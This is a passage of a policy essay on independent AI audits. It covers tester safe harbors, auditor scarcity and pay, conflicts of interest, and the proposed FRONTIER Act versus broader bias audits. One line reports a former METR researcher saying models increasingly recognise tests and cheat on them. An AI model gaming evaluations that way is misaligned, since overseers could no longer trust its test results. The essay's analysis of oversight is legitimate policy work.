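Researchers and industry groups have proposed parts of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish redacted reports and give the full versions to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, wants procedures for disclosing algorithmic harms and a role in audits for affected communities. The Hacking Policy Council thinks the security convention, including the ban on retaliation, should eventually apply to reports that an AI system is misaligned.

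A company could misuse secrecy by calling any embarrassing finding dangerous. If a jailbreak made a chatbot write racist abuse, for example, the company might insist on keeping the prompt secret, although the main harm would be to its reputation. The company shouldn't have the final say. A government testing institute could decide, provided that it answered quickly and researchers could publish if it didn't.

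Any rule that sends reports to companies first also depends on someone reading them. *Policy Pulse* reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used software tool curl, said only one in five of the vulnerabilities Anthropic's Mythos model identified in curl proved valid. The newsletter recommends that companies ask for a working demonstration or a proposed fix with each report. The equivalent for bias reports would be a minimum number of matched pairs, since a model may score the same résumé differently on two occasions.

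### One safe harbor or two

Most of the protection could be the same for both kinds of tester. Both need a promise that the company won't sue, a quick way to appeal a suspension, and someone other than the company to judge whether they acted in good faith. A single safe harbor would also help researchers whose work doesn't fit either description, such as those studying whether a model's safeguards are weaker in some languages.

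A safe harbor would have to set different rules on conduct for the two kinds of testing. Dangerous-capability testers should have to keep AI agents away from other people's computers, store harmful answers securely and follow the stricter publication rules. These precautions would needlessly burden bias testers who submit résumés to a chatbot, but no developer would accept a safe harbor for weapons research without them.

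Brundage and colleagues add a condition that would suit both. They want safe harbors to protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to pay for an accident. If a tester carelessly released an agent onto a hospital's network, the hospital should still be able to recover its losses. But best practice for this work is still developing, so somebody would have to write down what it requires before a researcher could rely on the protection.

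Companies could adopt such terms immediately, but they could also withdraw them. A law would be more dependable, and it could cover vendors of hiring software as well as the frontier developers that Longpre and colleagues' proposal mostly addressed. A vendor that sells only to employers may never give the public accounts, so a promise not to suspend researchers wouldn't help a bias tester, who would first need a right to query the tool.

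## Who can do the audits, and who pays them

Access and legal protection help little if too few people can do the testing, and there are few bias auditors and few dangerous-capability testers. Gerchick and colleagues could name only 11 auditors who had done New York City's published hiring audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the nonprofits and government institutes testing frontier models employed a few hundred specialists in total.

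### The hiring auditors

Over 16 months, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about nine (20 per cent) of the 44 reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, and BABL AI produced about seven (16 per cent). The other eight auditors averaged about two each. Few firms could support themselves on so few audits, so most presumably earn their money from other work.

An auditor can serve many employers at once if those employers lease the same software. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' reports. All of these results came from DCI's audits, and all but one concerned HireVue's tools. Reports for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to draw on the same analyses, which the city's rules on pooled data may well allow. This suggests that the city has been short of employers willing to commission audits more than it has been short of auditors.

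Little public evidence exists about these auditors' training. The city doesn't require any training, and Gerchick and colleagues counted the firms' reports without surveying their staff. A good hiring audit draws on statistics, employment law and industrial psychology, which includes the study of whether hiring tests predict job performance. But the audit the city requires is mostly division, so someone could publish one without knowing much about any of these subjects.

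### The frontier testers

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported, but its income had grown much faster. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had suggested that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

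Apollo Research is smaller. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 15 to 20, so unless it has grown a lot since January, the six people it promised OpenAI for four months are about a third of the organisation. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. It builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, so a lot of its work is unrelated to catastrophic risks.

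According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially less. The US has tried to add capacity by using outside companies. In February 2025 CAISI's predecessor chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. Scale mainly supplies training data for AI, so it might assess its own customers' models.

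More staff wouldn't solve everything. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to it with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost at least roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire basic audit of a frontier system.

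### Which skills overlap

Both kinds of auditor have to design a measurement, work out how uncertain the result is, keep records that someone else can check, and manage conflicts of interest. A statistician who has learned to do this for hiring software could do much of it for a frontier model.

Industrial psychologists may have more to offer than either group realises. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure a result is informative about a model outside the settings tested. Psychologists have the same worry about job applicants, who may do well on a test and badly at work. They are also used to people behaving differently because they know they are being assessed. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them.

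The rest of the work requires mostly different expertise. Bias auditors need to know discrimination law to judge when a low impact ratio might be unlawful. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires knowledge of virology and network security, and practice in drawing out a model's abilities. Testers may have to judge, for example, whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

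Frontier testers can't easily replace one another either. Apollo concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biology and Transluce on what happens inside models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. A large professional services firm could lead both bias audits and dangerous-capability testing this way, hiring different specialists for each.

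### What the credentials certify

ISO/IEC 42006 is the credential most likely to cause confusion. This 2025 international standard sets out the competence and procedures needed by organisations that audit and certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and reviews. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lists what a management system should contain. If a certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006, clients have some reason to trust its judgement of their paperwork and processes.

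That is useful for a compliance audit, whether it covers bias or dangerous capabilities. But the certifier doesn't have to calculate an impact ratio or try to get a model to design a weapon, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a résumé ranker with an impact ratio of 0.33.

Security credentials such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are well established, and some leading developers use conventional security auditors. But Brundage and colleagues say that checks on the security of model weights, and on attacks specific to machine learning, are much less developed. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has issued a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids fees that depend on the result. Meeting the standard is some evidence of how an evaluator behaves, but it doesn't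 show that the evaluator has the experts it needs, such as a virologist.

Brundage and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or drawing out a model's capabilities. Their list doesn't include discrimination, but it would be easy to add. Auditors of hiring tools and testers of frontier models would then share the first qualification, and their endorsements would distinguish them.

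### Whether they compete for the same people

The limited evidence available suggests that frontier testers compete for staff mainly with AI companies, although people who work on bias sometimes fear losing staff to frontier testing. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job advertisement online in March 2026, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR describes its salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies.

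At those salaries, the $5 million METR wanted for each line of work would pay between 11 and 20 researchers, before benefits or computing. A firm that calculates ratios of selection rates for employers would struggle to match those salaries, though the size of the gap is unknown without figures for its own pay. The public record shows no pattern of people moving between hiring audits and frontier testing, and no auditor in either field blaming the other for a shortage of staff. Nobody seems to have looked, however, so both may still happen. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers could plausibly do either job, but virologists and employment lawyers mostly couldn't.

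No notified body under the EU's AI Act can yet get approval for bias audits or dangerous-capability testing, so the number of these bodies can't show whether the same institutions could do both.

Competition for grants could hurt the academics and campaigners who test for bias uninvited. Unlike METR, New York's hiring auditors don't depend on donations, because they bill their clients. Large sums are going to work on frontier AI. *Funders*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which also fund many other causes. A grant to METR might therefore have replaced one for medical research or ocean conservation, or it might not have replaced any grant. Showing that it came at the expense of bias research would require comparing these funders' grants over several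 years.

Bias audits and dangerous-capability testing seem most likely to compete for staff at the large accountancy and consulting firms. Accountants already do most of the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Anthropic has hired Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The three leading auditors in New York are much smaller specialist firms. If a large firm had only a dozen people who understood AI, it would probably rather send them to a frontier developer than to an employer that needed a few ratios calculated. There is no direct evidence that any firm has made that choice, and a firm that built an AI practice for frontier work might later use it for hiring audits too.

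### When the client pays

In most of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a shortage of auditors makes this conflict of interest worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities.

Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The highest rating, AAA, meant that the agency considered a security among the safest investors could buy. If an analyst thought a security didn't deserve AAA, the bank could hire a more lenient agency. Agencies therefore lost income by being strict, which gave them a reason to be lenient even without bribes. Investors bore most of the cost when they were.

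In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) would behave as the rating agencies did, which also had government approval. The agencies' penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that stayed out of the boom would have lost its market share immediately. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

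AI companies' customers might not push for strict verifiers. The buyer of an office block wants the fire inspector to be strict because a fire would destroy the buyer's own property. Someone who buys access to an AI model would suffer only a small part of the harm if the model helped cause a disaster, and so may prefer the verifier that approves the new features.

It is even harder for auditors to be strict with a company that also pays them for consulting. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. They also worry about assessors who hold shares in AI companies. Former employees often can't sell theirs for some time. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other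 team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because a complete ban might leave too few experts.

There is a little evidence that auditors in New York are lenient. One auditor declares whether each tool has "passed" its standards, sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool, though employers may have kept the failures to themselves. There is little sign that employers shop around for auditors. Nearly all the tools with reports from both 2023 and 2024 had the same auditor in both years, though an employer happy with a lenient auditor would have no reason to switch.

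Refusing fees only partly frees an auditor from depending on the companies it tests. METR also turns down donations from frontier companies' employees, though Barnes had earlier said it was open to accepting them within limits. But it still needs the companies' permission to test their private models and, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side".

### Freedman's case for competing verifiers

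Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill on IVOs. He wants governments to set the required level of safety and license private organisations to check whether companies meet it. According to Scholl, Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about a model from the political choices governments have to make. Competition would give verifiers a reason to invent better tests, and a verifier that failed to secure the required results could lose its licence.

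Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Scholl sees the same danger, but they disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence would be enough to prevent it.

Who can do the audits and who pays the auditors depends on how soon anyone would notice a bad audit. A regulator who doubts a bias audit of a hiring tool can repeat the calculation from the same records. But if a lax verifier approves a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe will happen for five years. During that time the lax verifier will look as good as a careful competitor, which may go out of business.

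The threat to close a verifier also has to be credible. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accountancy firms because so few would remain. Frontier testing has a few hundred specialists, so a regulator with three licensed verifiers would hesitate to close one. Scholl's argument is more convincing where clients choose their verifiers and catastrophes are rare. Freedman's case is stronger for harms that show up quickly and often, such as discrimination in hiring, or if the regulator inspects the audits itself instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

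### Pooled funding

One remedy is to collect the money from the whole industry and have someone other than the audited company distribute it. CNBC reported that Anthropic, despite its own arrangement with Faculty, thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic also called for a possible licensing system and help for new evaluators in the policy framework it released in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

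The amounts needed are small by the industry's standards. A 0.1 per cent levy on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent commitments. Collecting it from a few frontier developers would be simple, but a levy on hiring software would have to reach many vendors and employers, some of which deny using such tools.

Somebody still has to control the funding pool. If the developers appointed its board, they could withhold money from a harsh evaluator collectively instead of individually.

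Insurers could pay instead. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to form an association to inspect and insure boilers, the beginning of the TÜV inspection companies. An inspector who works for the insurer has good reason to find defects, because the insurer pays for accidents. This arrangement might work for discrimination claims, which are frequent enough for an insurer to price. It would work less well for an engineered pandemic, because the damage could exceed the insurer's assets. Brundage and colleagues likewise see insurance as better suited to the ordinary risks of using AI than to the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models.

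A simpler precaution is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues note that a firm with other kinds of clients could stay under the limit more easily. This is one of the better arguments for letting the same firm do both kinds of audit, since an auditor that also checks hiring tools for 50 clients can afford to lose a frontier developer.

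### Assigning the auditor

A regulator could also choose the auditor, an option California's November recommendations suggest the state consider. The company would then gain nothing by looking for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors, but one experiment is encouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors the factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment would work alone. It is also much easier to check a pollution reading than to check whether an auditor tried hard enough to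 make a model misbehave.

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, because a verifier would get the same work whether or not it improved. A regulator could address part of this objection by giving more audits to firms whose earlier work proved accurate when checked. The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. If only two organisations can test for biological weapons and one has just advised the developer, only the other is left, so the assignment can't be random.

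### An auditor of auditors

Any of these systems would need someone to check the auditors' work. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their audits and can punish auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could pay more than a government department, which would help it recruit. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

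The board's most useful power might be to give a second auditor the same access as the first and have it repeat the work. Repeating a hiring audit would cost very little, since the second auditor needs the original records and perhaps a week. A frontier audit could take months to repeat and require another set of scarce specialists, so the board could repeat only a few, preferably without telling anyone in advance which ones.

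One board could supervise both bias auditors and dangerous-capability testers if its members understood both fields. The July plan for the commission that California legislators later dropped reserved one seat for an AI safety academic and another for the president of the state's accountancy board, but none for a specialist in discrimination. At least for frontier audits, the board would also have to hire its inspectors from the few hundred people whose work it was inspecting.

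## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over what an audit should cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would create a federal licensing system only for organisations that audit the largest frontier developers for catastrophic risks, and would stop states from imposing their own audits on the same subject. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has warned that industry proposals with a similar focus may miss harms to civil rights.

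### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two representatives released on 4 June. Under the draft, the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large frontier developers would have had to hire an IVO. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says the audits would have been twice a year.

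Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors split it up, and the rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the evaluators | The director of CAISI | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
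| Which developers must hire one | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| How often it reports | Twice a year | At least twice a year |
| What states may not regulate | How developers build AI models, for three years | Mainly how developers handle catastrophic risks, with no end date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a lower tier. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor wouldn't need a licence. The largest developers would need both kinds of audit. Counting spending as well as revenue would bring in some heavily funded start-ups that Illinois leaves out. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks,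 so a company couldn't pass by promising very little.

### What the evaluators would judge

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles Illinois's, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list and counts help with weapons only if that help isn't publicly available. The definition excludes discrimination. It also excludes deaths spread across separate incidents, such as 60 people dying one at a time from a chatbot's bad medical advice.

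A licensed evaluator would have to decide whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

That is a much harder question than whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose a model is likely to produce $200 billion in benefits but might help someone start a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 per cent, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model passes. At 3 per cent, it is $300 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one, and the estimate of benefits would probably come from the developer. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the benefits and the risk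 fall on different people.

Fathom, the group that developed the IVO idea, praises the bill for setting "one public standard". Its head, Andrew Freedman, has argued that licensed verifiers would keep the facts about a model separate from political choices. But under this definition, a private organisation would decide how to weigh benefits against risks, which is one of the most political choices, unless the Under Secretary's rules specified how to do it.

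Another Fathom article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* in the Washington Examiner, described the IVO in the June draft as an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's promises. The July text requires the evaluator to assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. The evaluator may well test models to do so, but the bill doesn't expressly require it. The Under Secretary could require testing when setting the minimum requirements for assessments.

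### Licences, access and immunity

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on whether to grant or revoke licences. An evaluator could hire a specialist, such as a biosecurity laboratory, for part of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole.

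The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it had verified models that didn't meet the standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first. This would help expose lax evaluators, which can otherwise look as good as careful ones until a catastrophe happens. However, developers would still choose their own evaluators. Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the market was.

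Evaluators would have broader rights of access than in Illinois. They could ask for access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. Their reports would have to describe any material limits on what they saw, and would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. Officials could get the full report on request. The bill requires ongoing assessment but doesn't require anyone to work inside a company, although Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) says it would "embed" evaluators in the laboratories.

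After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that was merely careless would owe nothing. One argument for this immunity is that an organisation of 50 people couldn't pay the damages from a pandemic and might otherwise refuse the work. But the immunity makes the threat of losing a licence nearly the only check on carelessness. A bias auditor wouldn't need the same protection, because discrimination claims are small enough to insure against.

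The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report if the danger isn't imminent. A developer would have to tell the evaluator within 14 days how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. But the section on evaluators doesn't expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations. If the danger were imminent, the evaluator would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

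### Which state laws would survive

The July bill would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to publishing information about risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The clauses on publishing and auditing cover only catastrophic risks.

The bill would almost certainly block Illinois's audit of frontier developers. It forbids states to enforce such requirements as well as to adopt them, so Illinois probably couldn't save its law by arguing that it isn't "new". The bill would also block New York's proposal for accredited verifiers. California's registry might survive because it places duties on auditors, not developers, though there would be few frontier audits left for it to cover. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

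The FRONTIER Act would leave New York City's hiring audit in place, because the audit requirement applies to employers and bias isn't a catastrophic risk. The bill also expressly preserves state civil rights laws that regulate the companies and people who use AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers Congress, likewise said states could still regulate harms involving employment and discrimination.

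State laws aimed at the makers of hiring software are a harder case. Suppose a state, having learned from New York City, orders vendors to give auditors their applicants' scores. The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds or trains an AI model for others to use, so most vendors would qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the protection for civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The answer probably wouldn't matter for this order, which concerns bias, because the auditing clause covers only catastrophic risks. An order to report biased results to the state would be less secure, because the clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and a vendor might argue that this includes a biased tool.

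The June draft was a bigger threat to such laws. Saxena describes it as covering whatever a developer does before deployment, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. A state law requiring vendors to have a résumé ranker audited before selling it could therefore have been suspended for three years.

Even under the July bill, a state couldn't require one audit of a general-purpose model to cover both discrimination and biological weapons, because it would have lost the authority to require the biological weapons part. The federal government and the states would run separate institutions.

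### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

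The next version may be quite different. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her outline would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, so officials could act on a bad report without waiting for an emergency. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

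It won't always be obvious which law is more protective. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need the compliance audit in the July federal bill but not the one in Illinois's law. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would need the Illinois audit but not the federal one. A court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause, or let both apply.

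*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes how the argument over state laws continued at a conference in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to three years of pre-emption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, whereas the July bill would permanently displace a smaller number of laws.

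### The case for a narrow audit

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in four areas, which did not include discrimination. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the policy framework Anthropic published that month proposes standards, licences and pooled funding for evaluators, and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic's focus has narrowed since 2024, when it listed harmful discrimination among its reasons for wanting outside oversight.

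People who favour a narrow audit can argue first that catastrophes are more severe, since nobody can reverse a pandemic. Fiefia, who wants states to keep most of their powers, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks because they cross state lines. This is a good reason to audit for catastrophes first but a weaker reason to leave discrimination out, since rare disasters and common injustices can both deserve an audit.

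Frontier testers are also scarce, and a law that gave them ten more subjects would leave them less time for each. But adding bias audits would take little of their time, because those audits mostly need different specialists. It would give more work to the regulator, which would have to judge the quality of both kinds of work.

Testability is less of an advantage than it seems. A developer can test a model's hacking ability before release, but not how fairly each employer will use it. But an impact ratio is easy to calculate from good records, while a capability test that finds nothing may prove little. The distinction between a model and its use is also not entirely clear. According to Fathom, OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations stresses that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget that evaluators give it. The FRONTIER Act also asks evaluators to weigh benefits against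 catastrophic risks, which no test can measure.

The most practical argument for a narrow law is political. Its supporters can reasonably say that adding bias audits now might mean getting no audits at all. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but the parties are far apart on discrimination. The Justice Department has called the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional, and President Trump could veto a bill that revived them.

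### The case for a broad one

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's work on AI governance, co-wrote research showing how Facebook's ad delivery could lead to biased outcomes, then worked at Meta on measuring and reducing bias in its products. According to Broadband Breakfast, a paper she co-wrote in September notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may overlook civil rights and liberties. The paper also warns of capture, in which an industry gains control of its overseers, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors.

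Evidence of present harm is the best argument for including discrimination. Studies of facial recognition and New York's published hiring audits have found gaps between groups. The evidence on catastrophes comes mostly from tests of what models can do, and from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack that did far less damage than the bill's definition requires. Legislators are therefore relying on a forecast when they regulate catastrophic risk, whereas discrimination is an existing problem. The limited evidence doesn't mean the danger is imaginary, because the audits are meant to allow action before the harm occurs.

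The concern about companies' influence has some support. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Kern said that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the state laws in New York and Illinois. Frontier developers have an interest in a definition of risk that excludes most of what their customers complain about. But safety advocates also wanted a narrow bill, and the committee system encouraged the sponsors to split the draft by subject. The worry about moats seems weaker for this bill, because its most expensive duties fall only on companies with billions in revenue.

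Another argument for auditing bias and dangerous capabilities together is that failures in both may have the same cause. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* observes that the companies racing to release products also decide whether those products are safe. The pressure to release quickly could lead a manager to ignore a failed bias test one month and a failed cybersecurity test the next. If an evaluator interviewing staff about biological weapons learned that someone had hidden the bias results, the FRONTIER Act would give the evaluator no clear reason to report it. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that one audit would find both problems, because a company could have an excellent biosecurity team and pay no attention to its hiring products.

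Bogen also says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to support them. New York City's employers could publish terrible ratios without changing anything, and a frontier developer might likewise publish an evaluator's recommendations without following them. Trahan's proposed power to order corrections might help with that, but a broader list of risks wouldn't.

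### Whether a broad audit becomes a checklist

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to testing the broad position, because its yearly audit covers both discrimination and public security. Its auditors mostly checked paperwork, as one would expect from Raji and colleagues' warning about vague corporate audits.

But New York City's narrow audit often amounted to filling in a spreadsheet too, and under Illinois's, auditors will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. Auditors seem to fall back on checklists when nobody has defined an adequate result, or when looking further would be expensive or unwelcome. A broad law makes this more likely because someone has to write criteria for more subjects, but it isn't inevitable, since a few of the EU's auditors were stricter.

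The FRONTIER Act isn't safe by this measure either. Although its subject is narrow, its standard is vague, so an evaluator asked whether benefits outweigh risks could easily end up checking only that the developer had written a document saying they do.

### Starting narrow and widening later

Supporters of a narrow law sometimes describe it as a first step. Licensing rules, secure ways to submit reports and tests of auditor independence would be useful if Congress later extended the law to cover discrimination.

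The July bill makes that step difficult. The Under Secretary could by regulation raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, so that the law covered fewer companies, but couldn't lower them or add a new kind of risk. Congress would have to amend the law to do either. The expert panels could advise only on catastrophic risks. By the time Congress acted, the licensed evaluators would be specialists in weapons and loss of control, and they would have little reason to ask for competitors. The EU planned better for this, since the European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law.

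Widening the bill immediately would also be risky for people who want bias audits. The July text would displace state audits on every subject it covers, and New York City's audit survives because bias isn't one of them. If Congress added a weak federal bias audit and kept the same pre-emption clause, applicants could end up with less protection than they have now. Trahan's outline would remove most of this risk because stronger state laws would stay in force. Whether to widen the bill therefore depends partly on what happens to pre-emption.

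### A common core with separate modules

Congress could also write one set of rules for all licensed AI auditors and a separate module for each subject. The common rules would cover conflicts of interest, record-keeping and the duty to disclose gaps in access. Each module would have its own experts, tests and publication rules. A company that sold only hiring software would need the bias module. A frontier developer would need the modules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus the bias module if it also sold a hiring tool.

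The FRONTIER Act already works a little like this within its own subject. It provides for expert panels on particular risks and lets evaluators subcontract to specialists. California's abandoned plan for two tiers of standards sorted audits by how demanding they were. That would have been less useful here, because a more demanding cybersecurity test still does not measure bias.

A bias module would need its own standard as well as its own experts. The bill's comparison of benefits and risks would not suit it, because a hiring tool's overall usefulness doesn't excuse unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a test as job-related, but that defence concerns a particular job rather than the software's value to the economy.

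Each module would also need a regulator for its subject. The Commerce Department would be an unlikely authority on employment discrimination, and the EEOC is rescinding much of its guidance on how to detect such discrimination. Congress could instead let Commerce enforce the common rules and leave the bias standard to the states, some of which have recently strengthened their laws against disparate impact. An auditor would then prove its independence once, to the federal government, and prove its knowledge of discrimination law to each state where it worked.
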